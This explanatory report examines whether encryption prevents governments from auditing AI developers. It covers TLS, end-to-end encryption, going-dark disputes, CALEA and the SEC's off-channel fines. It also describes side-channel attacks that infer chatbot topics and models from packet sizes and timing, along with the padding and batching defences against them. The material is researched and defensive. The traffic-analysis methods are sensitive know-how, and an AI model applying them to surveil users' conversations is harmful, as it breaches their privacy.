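# Encrypted Traffic, Private Infrastructure and the Auditing of AI Developers

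## What does encryption hide, and what would an AI auditor need to see?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Most web traffic is now encrypted. In 2015 Google's Chrome browser loaded roughly 30–45% of pages over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol. The share rose to 95–99% by around 2020 and has mostly stayed there since (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025, *HTTPS by default*). Someone who taps a cable today therefore gets very little readable text, and governments have long argued with technology companies about how encryption affects law enforcement.

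The companies that build the most capable AI systems do so in private data centres, and a government that sets rules for them has to find out whether they comply. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) observes that authorities often depend on what the companies report about themselves, and that the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results. If regulators cannot read traffic on an encrypted private network, they may be unable to enforce rules on an AI developer either. Whether that follows depends on what encryption hides, from whom, and on what there is to see inside a developer.

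### Transport encryption

Transport encryption protects data between the two ends of a connection, such as a user's browser and a company's server. The usual method is Transport Layer Security (TLS), and Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets out the current version. A connection opens with a "handshake":

1. The browser sends a greeting with a random number, the protocol versions and ciphers it supports, and its half of a key exchange.
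2. The server chooses among those options and replies with its own half. The two halves fix a set of shared keys, and both sides encrypt everything after this point.
3. The server sends a certificate and a signature, which show the browser that it has reached the real site and not an impostor.
4. Browser and server exchange data in chunks called records, each encrypted separately under the shared keys.

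In step 2, the browser and server, which share no secret beforehand, agree on one while an eavesdropper watches. In the classic version, the Diffie–Hellman exchange, everyone knows a large prime number p and a base g. The browser picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p (the remainder after dividing g^a by p). The server picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get g^(ab) mod p. The eavesdropper has seen both messages but has no known practical way to compute the shared number from them, provided p is large enough.

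Each side uses a fresh secret for the exchange and can then discard it. Older versions of TLS also allowed a mode in which the server's long-term key protected the exchange, so anyone who recorded the traffic and later obtained that key could decrypt all of it. Version 1.3 dropped that mode, so seizing the long-term key no longer lets an auditor decrypt recorded traffic. An auditor looking for past content must therefore rely mainly on the data the two ends have kept.

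The browser and the server hold the encryption keys, so the company that runs the server can read whatever arrives. When someone types a question into a chatbot, TLS keeps the internet provider from reading it, but the AI company's server decrypts it to produce an answer.

### End-to-end encryption

With end-to-end encryption, only users' devices hold the keys, so the company doesn't have them. Without it, a mail or chat service may encrypt a message at every hop and still hold the readable text on its servers. *Effects of Pervasive Encryption on Operators* (Moriarty and Morton, 2018) points out this weakness.

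Messaging Layer Security, a standard for encrypted group chats, keeps the keys from the messaging company. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture*, by Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, describes how each device makes a pair of keys, keeps the private one and uploads the public one to a "delivery service", which the company usually runs. To start a group with Bob, Alice's device fetches Bob's public key and uses it to encrypt a welcome message containing what his device needs to work out the group's secret. The delivery service carries that message but cannot open it, because only Bob's device has the matching private key. The members then derive their message keys from the group secret. Even a malicious delivery service cannot recover the group key or add itself to the group.

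The design is weaker where it relies on an "authentication service" to confirm that a public key is Bob's. Whoever controls that service could vouch for a false key and impersonate him.

### Why metadata stays visible

Both kinds of encryption leave metadata visible, which shows who connects to whom, when, and how much data passes. Some of this is unavoidable, because a network needs an address to deliver a packet, and anyone watching the line can time and measure the packets.

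Size is more revealing than it sounds. Modern ciphers typically combine the data with a stream of key-derived bytes, one for one, so the scrambled version is as long as the original plus a small constant. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write this as:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

Chatbots usually send their answers in small pieces as the model produces them, so an observer can see the sizes of the encrypted pieces and the time between them. TLS does not hide these sizes by default, but it lets both ends add filler to their records to obscure them, which means sending more data.

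TLS 1.3 alone also leaves the website's name readable in the browser's first message. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, describes the name as perhaps the most sensitive information still unencrypted, and specifies an extension that encrypts it. Even with the extension, an observer can tell which hosting provider the browser has contacted, and may learn the site from its IP address or from an unencrypted lookup of its name.

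In end-to-end encrypted messaging, the company still collects metadata. Beurdouche and colleagues note that a delivery service can work out who belongs to a group by watching one message go out to the same set of devices. Phone notifications can also identify a user without either company involved decrypting anything. An investigator can ask the messaging company for the identifier it uses to notify a particular account, then ask the operator of the notification system whose device that is.

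### Three places to observe from

What an observer learns depends on where the observer has access. An internet provider or an agency tapping the connection sees metadata and encrypted content.

How much a company can see of the data it carries or hosts for others depends on who holds the encryption keys. A conventional email provider can read the messages on its servers, while a company that offers end-to-end encrypted messaging cannot. A cloud company that rents out computers has billing records and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell large-scale training from other work and to estimate its size. They also say that a cloud company cannot confirm finer details, such as which training data a customer used or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data.

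The last place is the endpoint, where the data is readable. In a private chat, the endpoints are the participants' phones. In a chatbot conversation, they are the user's device and the AI company's server. One firm can also hold several of these positions, since many companies fill two or more of the roles of network operator, host and application provider, as Moriarty and Morton remark.

### Inside an AI developer

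Advanced AI runs on specialised chips. A data centre holds tens of thousands of them, and fast internal networks join them into clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines a large-scale cluster as one with the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips, and puts frontier development (work on the most capable models) near the hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. Some developers run their own data centres, while others rent from cloud companies or partner closely with them.

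Developers use these chips for two jobs. The first, training, sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The chips process large amounts of data, adjust the weights a little, exchange the adjustments with one another and repeat. For frontier models, this usually takes months. The developer saves snapshots along the way and may later train the model further on smaller, specialised datasets. People measure the work, called compute, in chip-hours or in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). The product is a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

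Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. A public inference service takes prompts from customers over the internet and sends answers back. Employees can use the same model internally, along with models that the company has not released and may never release. A regulator who looks only at public products would miss this internal use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent auditors should examine it because a model can cause harm without reaching an outside customer.

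The developer can choose to keep logs of all this activity, including which jobs ran on which chips, who opened the weight files, what users asked and what went wrong.

Encryption is common inside these facilities too. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance in 2013, Google and Yahoo began encrypting traffic on the private links between their own data centres. An AI developer can do the same and can also encrypt its stored weights, but it usually holds the keys. Its chips need the data in usable form to compute with it, so whoever runs the machines can read the data unless the work runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip meant to shut out even the machine's operator.

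### What a regulator would want to check

Many possible rules on AI can be restated as claims about models, data and code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives several examples. A duty to block dangerous requests becomes a claim about a deployed model's inputs and outputs. A halt on developing a risky model becomes a claim that no stronger model with a suspect training history exists. Rules on a company's general cybersecurity are harder to restate this way, since they concern staff, buildings and access rights.

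Brundage and colleagues list what auditors may need from a developer, from model weights and system logs to board minutes and informal conversations with employees. The table pairs six kinds of rule with evidence drawn largely from that list, and shows whether the evidence ever leaves the developer's network.

| Rule | Evidence an auditor needs | Does it cross an outside network? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold (duties for training runs above a set FLOP) | Training-run records and chip allocation logs, set against total capacity | Not routinely; a cloud company may hold usage records |
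| Required tests | The model, including a version with few safeguards; test methods, results and logs | Only if outside testers query the model remotely |
| Safeguards in deployment | Filters, monitoring tools, samples of prompts and answers | Customers' prompts and answers do, under TLS; the filters do not |
| Security of weights | Access controls and logs, results of trial break-ins | The weights may, when the developer moves them between sites or a thief takes them |
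| Incident reporting | Internal reports, staff messages, user complaints | Complaints and filed reports do; internal records mostly stay inside |
| Limits on internal use | Usage logs, a list of unreleased models, staff interviews | Mostly not, apart from encrypted links for remote staff |

A public AI service constantly exchanges encrypted prompts and answers with its users over the internet, but a training run in a single data centre may send almost nothing outside, because most of its traffic passes between chips in the same cluster. Even a perfect wiretap on the public internet would therefore miss most of the evidence in the table.

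*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives several reasons why testing the public product from outside does not provide the missing information. Such tests miss non-public uses, a dishonest developer might recognise the tester and serve a better-behaved model, and a model's answers do not establish how the developer trained it.

Some rules also require proof that something did not happen, which genuine records can provide only if they are complete. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of knowing whether a company has disclosed every relevant system and training run. For a compute threshold, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a possible solution. The developer accounts for every workload (every job its chips have run), shows that none contributed to a forbidden training run, and shows that the workloads add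 up to the full capacity of its data centres.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and an auditor looks at 90 days of records. The chips could have supplied 21.6 million chip-hours in that time. If the records account for 18 million, the missing 3.6 million are enough to run the whole cluster for 15 days. The chips may have been idle or training something during those hours. The calculation also covers only the chips the auditor knows about. Brundage and colleagues describe this kind of accounting as technically hard, and expect auditors to take the company's compute figures on trust in less demanding audits.

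### The argument in premises

The case that governments cannot enforce rules on AI developers takes these facts and draws a parallel with encrypted communications. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. To enforce a rule, a government must be able to observe whether the people it binds are following it.
2. Nobody can observe encrypted, private activity from outside.
3. Training and deploying AI models are encrypted, private activities: they take place on the developer's own or rented machines, and encryption protects what travels between those machines and the outside world.
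4. Therefore governments cannot enforce rules on the training or deployment of AI models.

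## Can governments enforce rules on traffic they cannot read?

The first two steps of that argument come from a decades-old dispute over encryption in phones, email and messaging. Governments have been enforcing laws on people who encrypt their communications for more than thirty years, so the claim can be checked against that record.

### The case that encryption defeats the law

The boldest argument that governments cannot enforce such rules comes from Timothy May, a former Intel physicist and a founder of the cypherpunks, activists who wanted everyone to have strong encryption. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988), May predicted networks on which two people could trade and sign contracts without learning each other's legal names. Software would encrypt each message and send it through a chain of relays so that nobody could trace it, and traders would rely on reputation instead of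 courts. A state that could not see a deal or identify the parties could not tax or forbid it. May conceded that tax evaders and drug dealers would benefit and that a market in assassinations might appear, but he thought the state could not stop these networks from spreading.

May's prediction depends on the relays as well as on encryption, because everyday encryption leaves the metadata visible. It therefore applies to people who stay anonymous as well as private, which takes much more effort than installing a messaging app.

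Police officers and ministers make a narrower complaint, that they no longer have anywhere to take a warrant. *End-to-End Encryption* (2021), a paper from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, traces lawful interception in Britain to the General Post Office that Oliver Cromwell established in 1657. Letters passed through an office where an official could open them, and telephone exchanges later made calls open to interception in the same way, but no intermediary can read end-to-end encrypted messages.

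Officials call their inability to read encrypted traffic "going dark". *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) collects some of their statements. James Comey, then director of the FBI, said in 2014 that his agency wanted to use "the front door", with court orders and clear legal guidance. In January 2015 the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked whether his country should allow a means of communication "which we cannot read". The officials' case is strongest for crimes such as planning an attack or sharing images of child abuse, where the message may be the main evidence or even the crime itself.

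Moriarty and Morton catalogued the jobs that network operators had done by inspecting the contents of traffic, including filtering content, catching spam and malware, diagnosing faults and storing popular material close to users. As encryption covers more of each packet, operators have to infer more from traffic patterns, which is less accurate. A webmail session, for instance, produces different patterns in different browsers. Several internet providers resisted encryption by interfering with the exchange that turns it on between mail servers, so that the mail travelled in readable form.

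Even so, Moriarty and Morton say that packet sizes and the outer address information usually give operators a fairly accurate picture of the traffic. Operators most clearly lose the ability to screen everyone's content automatically, without suspecting anyone in particular. A rule that depends on such screening becomes hard to enforce once the traffic is encrypted.

### What the US wiretap law requires, and what it leaves out

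The United States faced an earlier version of this problem when phone companies replaced copper lines with fibre-optic ones. *Encryption and Globalization* (Swire and Ahmad, 2012) describes how police once touched a wire to the copper line outside a suspect's house and listened to the current it picked up. This method picks up no sound from a fibre-optic line.

Congress responded in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires phone companies to build wiretapping into their networks. A company that receives a valid order must be able to:

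- isolate one customer's calls and intercept their content;
- identify the numbers at each end;
- deliver both to the government in a usable form;
- do all this without alerting the customer or exposing other people's calls.

Swire and Ahmad point out that moving the tap from the street to the phone company's switch made wiretapping easier, because the switch could send a call straight to an agent's office.

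CALEA has two large gaps. First, Congress exempted "information services", which kept the early internet out of the law. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network, but email and most messaging apps remain outside it. Second, a carrier need not decrypt a customer's communication unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to decrypt it. A phone company that offered end-to-end encryption without keeping the keys could meet its duty by handing over data it cannot read.

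CALEA worked because a few phone companies carried nearly all calls, and the government knew who they were. Congress could regulate those companies without needing better wiretapping technology. On the internet, as Swire and Ahmad stress, a message may cross equipment belonging to many different companies, universities and amateurs, so there is no similarly short list of firms that can do the tapping.

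### Three rounds of the going-dark debate

Peter Swire, a law professor who chaired a White House working group on encryption in the 1990s, co-wrote *Encryption and Globalization 15 Years Later* (2026). Its abstract, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier reprints in *End-to-End Encryption and “Going Dark”* (2026), divides the encryption debate into three rounds.

The first round of this debate was the "crypto wars" of the 1990s. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption, and the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, a device that would encrypt phone calls while officials kept copies of the keys for use under court order, an arrangement called key escrow. The proposal failed, and in 1999 the administration let companies export strong encryption largely without restriction.

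In Round 2, from roughly 2010 to 2015, encryption in transit became widespread. Police could no longer read much of the traffic they intercepted, but they could take a court order to the cloud company at the other end. Swire and his co-authors call this a "golden age of surveillance". People had moved their letters, photographs and diaries onto company servers, and they carried phones that recorded their movements.

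Round 3 is the current dispute over end-to-end encryption. Swire and his co-authors think the golden age has continued through it. The Internet Society's *Solving Crime Without Breaking Encryption* (2026) likewise argues that encryption blocks some content but police have access to more data than before. Both groups advocate strong encryption, and their point only partly answers the police, who can have more data overall and still lack the conversation they need. A location history, for example, can show that two suspects met but not what they planned.

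Court records give some idea of how much encryption hinders police. *Going dark?* (2021) examined Dutch criminal cases and found that police used more special investigative powers against offenders who used PGP, an encryption program, than against those who used WhatsApp. WhatsApp is also end-to-end encrypted, so this compares a tool that offenders had sought out with an everyday app. The extra work takes police time and taxpayers' money. In one comparison of 196 investigations, other people were implicated in 71% of cases where police had data from a server or phone, and in 56% of cases where they had none. The difference did not meet the study's strict threshold for statistical significance. Court records also omit investigations that police abandoned because they could not read enough to bring charges, so they probably understate the harm to enforcement.

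### Five ways end-to-end encryption works in practice

The 2026 article's main technical contribution is to separate five scenarios that people all call end-to-end encryption. A reader's comment beneath Schneier's notice lists them as true end-to-end encryption, cloud backup, software as a service, on-device scanning and the "ghost protocol". The scenarios differ in where readable text exists and who can access it.

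| Scenario | Where someone can read the text | What a government can try |
|---|---|---|
| True end-to-end encryption | Only on the participants' devices | Seize or hack a device, or persuade a participant to share |
| Cloud backup | Also in a stored copy, if the backup company holds the key | Order the company to hand over the copy |
| Software as a service | On the servers of an online service that is itself one of the ends | Order the service to hand over its records |
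| On-device scanning | On the phone, where software checks messages before encrypting them | Require the company to scan and report matches |
| Ghost protocol | On the device of an investigator whom the company has secretly added to the chat | Order the company to add the investigator |

The last two rows describe changes that a government would have to impose on a product. The others are already common, and even the first leaves police with options. Schneier (2026) reports in *Using Device Linking to Eavesdrop on WhatsApp and Signal* that German customs investigators have used the feature that lets people read WhatsApp or Signal on a laptop. They link their own computer to a suspect's account, either with the suspect's phone in hand or by capturing a verification code, and the app then delivers the messages to them without anyone breaking the encryption. This method requires a suspect and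 some effort for each account, so it cannot replace screening a whole population.

The British government sought access to encrypted backups by serving Apple with a technical capability notice, which *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order* (Schneier, 2026) describes as a secret order to change a service so that investigators can use their powers. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud data on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot open the data even under a lawful order. Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government refused to confirm the notice existed until a tribunal did so on 19 November 2026. The tribunal has yet to rule on whether the notice was lawful. The anoni.net community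 (2026), in *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, expects a hearing in the first half of 2027 and notes that users elsewhere could still switch the feature on.

Courts can also order a company to keep end-to-end encryption out of a product. Meta had already announced that it would remove end-to-end encryption from Instagram when a court required it to keep that decision in place for five years, according to the law firm Crowell's *The Next Saga in the End to End Encryption Debate*.

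A government that cannot break a cipher can sometimes get a large company to stop offering it. This affects people who use the software that came with their phone. It has much less effect on a criminal gang that pays for its own software, and *Going dark?* reports that well-funded offenders had begun to develop their own encrypted platforms.

### The objection to back doors

A back door is a deliberate way around encryption. Key escrow is one form, and a legal limit on the strength of encryption has much the same effect. Such measures seem to restore the police's lost ability to read traffic, so the objections to them matter.

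Swire and Ahmad's central objection is the "least trusted country" problem. If one government can demand escrowed keys, others can do the same, and people in different countries talk to one another. They ask how secure India would feel if Pakistan could also use the keys. Once enough countries have access, the security of a conversation depends on the government its participants trust least.

Accidents get more likely too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each country's key store has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n stores leaks is:

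1 − 0.99ⁿ

This probability is 1% with one store, about 18% with 20, and about 87% with 200. The real probabilities are unknown, but it is hard to dispute that the risk rises with the number of stores.

Weak keys create the same exposure even without a key store. When Swire and Ahmad wrote, Indian law limited encryption keys to 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. A computer testing a billion keys a second can try them all in 18 minutes. Trying every 128-bit key at that speed would take around 10²² years. India's outsourcing industry handled health and financial data from Europe and the United States, so enforcing the limit would have exposed people outside India too.

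Long keys protect traffic only while the encryption method itself remains secure. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged the operators of national security systems to move immediately to newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agency added that adversaries were already storing encrypted data to decrypt later. Traffic that is unreadable today may therefore become readable, but a government can hardly base enforcement on that possibility, and its enemies may also be able to exploit any weakness it finds.

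Supporters of access reply that better engineering could limit the danger. CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency response team, doubts this. It accepts that key-splitting schemes can look workable on a slide and may work in a laboratory, but says that encryption systems have too often failed because of mistakes in implementation. Experience with CALEA also gives reason for doubt. In 2024 US officials disclosed that hackers working for China had broken into American phone companies and copied some of the information that police had requested under court orders. On a Lawfare podcast, the security scholar Susan Landau brought up CALEA when asked about "responsibly managed encryption", some officials' term for schemes in which another party stores the keys. Preneel notes that even some former heads of American security agencies publicly opposed key escrow in 2015.

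Researchers are still looking for ways to give governments access without weakening everyone's security. In *Security Is Not Enough*, Monteiro (2026) argues that critics should not rest their whole case on this research failing, because privacy is at stake even if the engineering succeeds. European human rights law gives this argument some support. The campaign group Index on Censorship reads the 2024 judgment in Podchasov v Russia as holding that a duty to weaken encryption for all users violates the right to private life.

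The security objection looks strong against any back door that works remotely on everyone, but it has less force against seizing a particular suspect's phone, which doesn't give every other government the same power. A broad ban on end-to-end encryption would also affect far more than chat. Swire and his co-authors count TLS and the private networks companies use for remote work as forms of it, and note that US and EU law now requires some security designs that depend on it.

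### Fining banks for messages they did not keep

Financial regulators have enforced a rule on private messaging without using a back door or intercepting messages. US law requires a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for clients or for itself, to keep its business communications for at least three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces that duty, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces similar duties on firms that deal in futures and swaps. Both agencies rely on the saved messages when they investigate fraud or market manipulation.

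Many bankers and traders nevertheless did business by text and WhatsApp on their personal phones, where their employers saved nothing. Regulators call this "off-channel" communication. The rule catches it as follows:

1. The duty to keep a business message falls on the firm, whatever app the employee used. Firms usually comply by allowing only channels that store a copy automatically.
2. If an employee uses a private app and the firm saves no copy, the firm has broken the rule. The regulator has to show that the message concerned business, and need not prove that it contained anything dishonest.
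3. The evidence comes from the ends of the conversation. Phones may still hold the messages, the other party may have a copy, and firms may report themselves.
4. The agency fines the firm, which then has a reason to police its own staff.

In the first big case, in December 2021, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million and admitted that between 2018 and 2020 employees had often discussed business on personal devices and the firm had not preserved the messages. Some of these employees were managing directors and supervisors whose job was to enforce the firm's policy. The SEC said the firm had also frequently failed to search those devices when it answered subpoenas, which had hindered other investigations. The CFTC fined the firm a further $75 million.

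In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms, and the CFTC announced penalties of $710 million against 11 institutions. Each firm gathered messages from the personal devices of only a sample of its bankers and traders, but this was enough to show that unrecorded business messaging was widespread among senior and junior staff. In September 2024 the SEC charged Qatalyst Partners, an investment bank, but imposed no penalty because the bank had reported itself and fixed the problem.

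By its own count, the SEC had charged more than 100 firms in the campaign and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties by the end of its 2024 fiscal year. The CFTC's penalties passed $1 billion in August 2023.

Punishing firms for missing records, as the agencies did, has limits. Nobody can say what was in the messages that employees deleted, so some fraud may have gone undetected while the firm was fined only for poor record-keeping. A sample can reveal a common habit but will easily miss one careful trader who uses disappearing messages. The fines were also small. JPMorgan Chase's $200 million in penalties came to roughly 0.4% of the approximately $48 billion it earned in 2021. A firm with something terrible to hide might well prefer the fine, so the duty to keep records only works on such a firm if the penalty for a missing record is close to the penalty for what the record would have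 shown.

### Which rules survive encryption

A government can enforce rules on an activity it cannot observe by requiring someone to keep records of it and punishing them if the records are missing, so the argument's first premise, that enforcement requires observation, is too strong. The government must be able to identify whoever keeps the records, and they must have assets or a licence to lose. It also needs some independent evidence, such as a customer's copy of a message or an employee willing to talk, because otherwise a firm could leave things out undetected. The second premise, that nobody can observe encrypted activity from outside, is true of most content in transit but has little bearing on the devices at each end.

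Encryption therefore weakens rules least when they apply to identifiable firms that must keep records. Banks are the clearest example, and phone companies under CALEA come close. Rules on messaging companies are only partly enforceable. Governments can find these companies and order them to change their products, but companies that hold no keys have no readable messages to hand over, and their most determined users can switch to software that no company controls.

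Encryption weakens enforcement most when rules apply to scattered private individuals. Two people who exchange illegal images over a truly end-to-end encrypted app have no duty to keep records, and neither is likely to complain. The police need a lead from somewhere else, perhaps a victim or a phone seized in another case, and then they have to spend money and use intrusive powers on each suspect in turn. They do catch people this way, but they can no longer check everyone.

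## What does encrypted AI traffic reveal to someone who cannot decrypt it?

Encryption stops police from reading everyone's messages, but they could still screen traffic if its metadata revealed the topic. Conversations with AI chatbots are unusually vulnerable to such screening because of how chatbots deliver their answers.

### Why streamed answers leak

A chatbot streams its answer, sending it in small pieces that are each a token (a word or part of a word) or a short group of tokens. Each encrypted piece is as long as its text plus a constant, so an eavesdropper who works out the constant can subtract it to find the length of the text.

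*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the constant for DeepSeek's chatbot was 102 bytes. It also shows that models split words differently. In its example, a DeepSeek model splits "severability" into "sever" and "ability", so an eavesdropper sees lengths of 5 and 7. A GPT model splits it into "se", "ver" and "ability", which gives 2, 3 and 7.

Timing also reveals information about the text. Some services save time by guessing several tokens at once and keeping those the model confirms, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts than unusual text.

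In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used token lengths to recover the text of chatbot responses. They trained a language model to turn sequences of lengths into likely sentences. Each chatbot's recognisable writing style made this easier. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, added a defence after the researchers contacted it.

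### Searching for one topic

In *Whisper Leak*, the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or set an easier goal. An eavesdropper looking for one sensitive topic only has to recognise it, and doesn't need the words. The experiment worked as follows:

1. McDonald and Bar Or used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They took 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora.
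2. They put the questions to 28 models, asking each money-laundering version 100 times and each unrelated question once. They recorded the sizes of the encrypted records and the gaps between them.
3. They trained classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) on the recordings, and tested them on 20 versions of the question that they had left out of the training.

A classifier's precision is the share of the conversations it flags that concern the target topic, and its recall is the share of all conversations on that topic that it flags. McDonald and Bar Or projected both measures for a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, the classifier could reach 100% precision at 5 to 20% recall, so it would raise no false alarms but miss most of the target conversations. For eight of those 17, precision stayed at 100% even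 at 50% recall. For the remaining 11 of the 28, precision at 20% recall was 1.5% or less.

The test covered one topic and one question per conversation. Longer conversations would probably give an eavesdropper more data, but the variety of real networks and users would make the topic harder to identify. The unrelated questions were a random mix, so the results give little evidence of whether a classifier could tell money laundering from a similar subject such as tax evasion.

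### False alarms among a million conversations

Rare targets make even a small false-alarm rate costly. Suppose an agency monitors a million conversations, of which 100 concern the topic it is looking for, and its classifier catches 90 of them. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags about 10,000 innocent conversations:

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Fewer than one flag in 100 is then correct. The false-alarm rate has to fall a very long way before most of the flags are right:

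| False-alarm rate | Innocent conversations flagged | Target conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90 | 90% |

*Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018) gives the general rule that most flags are wrong if the false-alarm rate is higher than the share of cases of interest, even if the classifier catches every real case. In this example that share is 0.01%.

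The 100% precision in *Whisper Leak* assumes the same ratio, one target conversation in 10,000, and the experiment was too small to establish that precision. Even if the classifier had been tested on all 11,716 unrelated questions without a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 in 11,716, or about 0.026%, by the statistical rule of three. Among a million conversations, that would mean some 256 false alarms, against 20 correct flags at 20% recall. For three of the OpenAI models, projected precision falls from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall, which is about what a single false alarm would cause in a test with 2,300 unrelated questions. *Whisper Leak* itself advises a conservative reading of these projections. The leak is real, but the 100% figure is too uncertain to justify either planning a surveillance programme or dismissing one.

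Research on Tor gives a better idea of how well classifiers work on real traffic. Tor is a network that hides which websites people visit by passing their traffic through three volunteer-run computers. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, recorded real users' traffic at the first computer, without storing the users' addresses, and added their own visits to a set of target pages. When about one visit in 11 was to a target page, the best classifier reached 95.6% precision and 92.2% recall. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 0.4% of visits to other pages. If only 100 of a million visits were to target pages, the same classifier would flag about 4,200 visits wrongly and 92 correctly.

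An agency can improve its accuracy by watching the same person for longer. If errors were independent, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag three conversations in a row only once in a million times. But the errors probably aren't independent, because a tax lawyer whose questions resemble the target topic in one conversation will ask similar questions in others.

### Recognising the model and the task

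Encrypted traffic can also reveal which model is answering. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, using ten small open models on their own server. They wrote 60 prompts in six categories, such as summaries, computer code and adversarial requests, and sent each prompt to each model 100 times, for a total of 60,000 interactions. Their classifier identified the right model 97.7% of the time from the sizes, directions and timing of the encrypted packets.

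Most of the signal came from bursts, which are uninterrupted runs of packets travelling in the same direction. A classifier was right 87% of the time using only the number of bytes in each burst of the answer, and 23% of the time using only the answer's total size. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The classifier could also tell apart two models built on the same base, one of which had extra training in scientific reasoning. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the traffic identifies the whole serving system, including the software that packages the answer, and not just the model's design.

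Recognising the kind of prompt was harder. The headline accuracy is 76.7%, but the detailed results show 65.1% using all the traffic and 67.4% using only the answers. Random guessing would give 16.7%. The classifier most often confused coding prompts with mathematical ones, since both produce structured answers with many steps.

The experiment also covered teams of AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a job. The classifier was about 85% accurate at identifying which of ten kinds of task a team was doing. With traffic from only one agent, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised. Accuracy fell to 52% when the classifier had been trained on teams organised differently, so an observer would need to know something about how the agents worked together.

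These were all closed-world tests, meaning every recording belonged to a category the classifier had trained on. A real observer would also meet models and tasks it had never seen, and would have to recognise them as unfamiliar. The observer in the tests also knew where each interaction began and ended, and the traffic did not come from a commercial service, where many users share the machines and the load changes from minute to minute. Accuracy held up fairly well as the number of candidate models grew, falling from 98.5% with five to 92.2% with twenty.

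### What padding and batching achieve

Providers have two main defences. Padding adds random filler to each piece of the answer, so the piece's size no longer matches the length of its text. Batching sends several tokens together, which hides the length of each one and much of the timing.

McDonald and Bar Or measured the effect of each defence with a score that summarises the attack's precision across all levels of recall, where 100% is perfect. Padding lowered the score for Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in batches of five lowered the score for OpenAI's version of the same model from 98.2% to 94.8%, although batching worked much better on most other models. Adding fake packets had a similar effect but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

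Even small reductions like these matter a great deal when the target is rare. In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 98.6%, with projected precision of 100% at 10% recall. Microsoft's version scored 93.4%, with projected precision of 2.3% at the same recall. This helps explain why McDonald and Bar Or consider the padding on Microsoft's Azure service enough to remove the practical risk, though they were judging their employer's fix. OpenAI, Mistral and xAI had also added protections by November 2025, while other providers declined or never replied.

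Users often don't get this protection. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues surveyed seven common ways of delivering AI answers and found full defences in only one, the chatbots that large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves. The same companies' interfaces for programmers only grouped a few tokens together. When another firm built its own chatbot on top of a protected service, its software usually streamed the answer to the user token by token, which undid the protection. In the six weaker arrangements, a classifier picked the correct topic of medical and legal questions from ten options between 73% and 98% of the time. This was again a closed-world test, and the attackers had collected thousands of recordings from each application beforehand.

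Hiding the traffic pattern completely takes a lot of extra bandwidth. A sender can transmit at a constant rate whether or not there is anything to send, which in theory removes every difference between conversations. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) puts the extra bandwidth for one such scheme for web browsing at more than 100%. A scheme that reshapes the bursts of traffic needed about 31% more bandwidth and added 34% to the delay, according to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026). Several defences hid only sizes or only timing, and attackers broke them using whatever remained visible. One recent defence reportedly stopped 97% of attacks with less than 2% extra bandwidth, but low-overhead schemes have a poor record once attackers adapt to them.

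A simpler option for AI providers is to stop streaming and send the whole answer at once. An eavesdropper would then see little more than the total size and the delay, but users would wait longer for the first word.

### What a regulator could do with these signals

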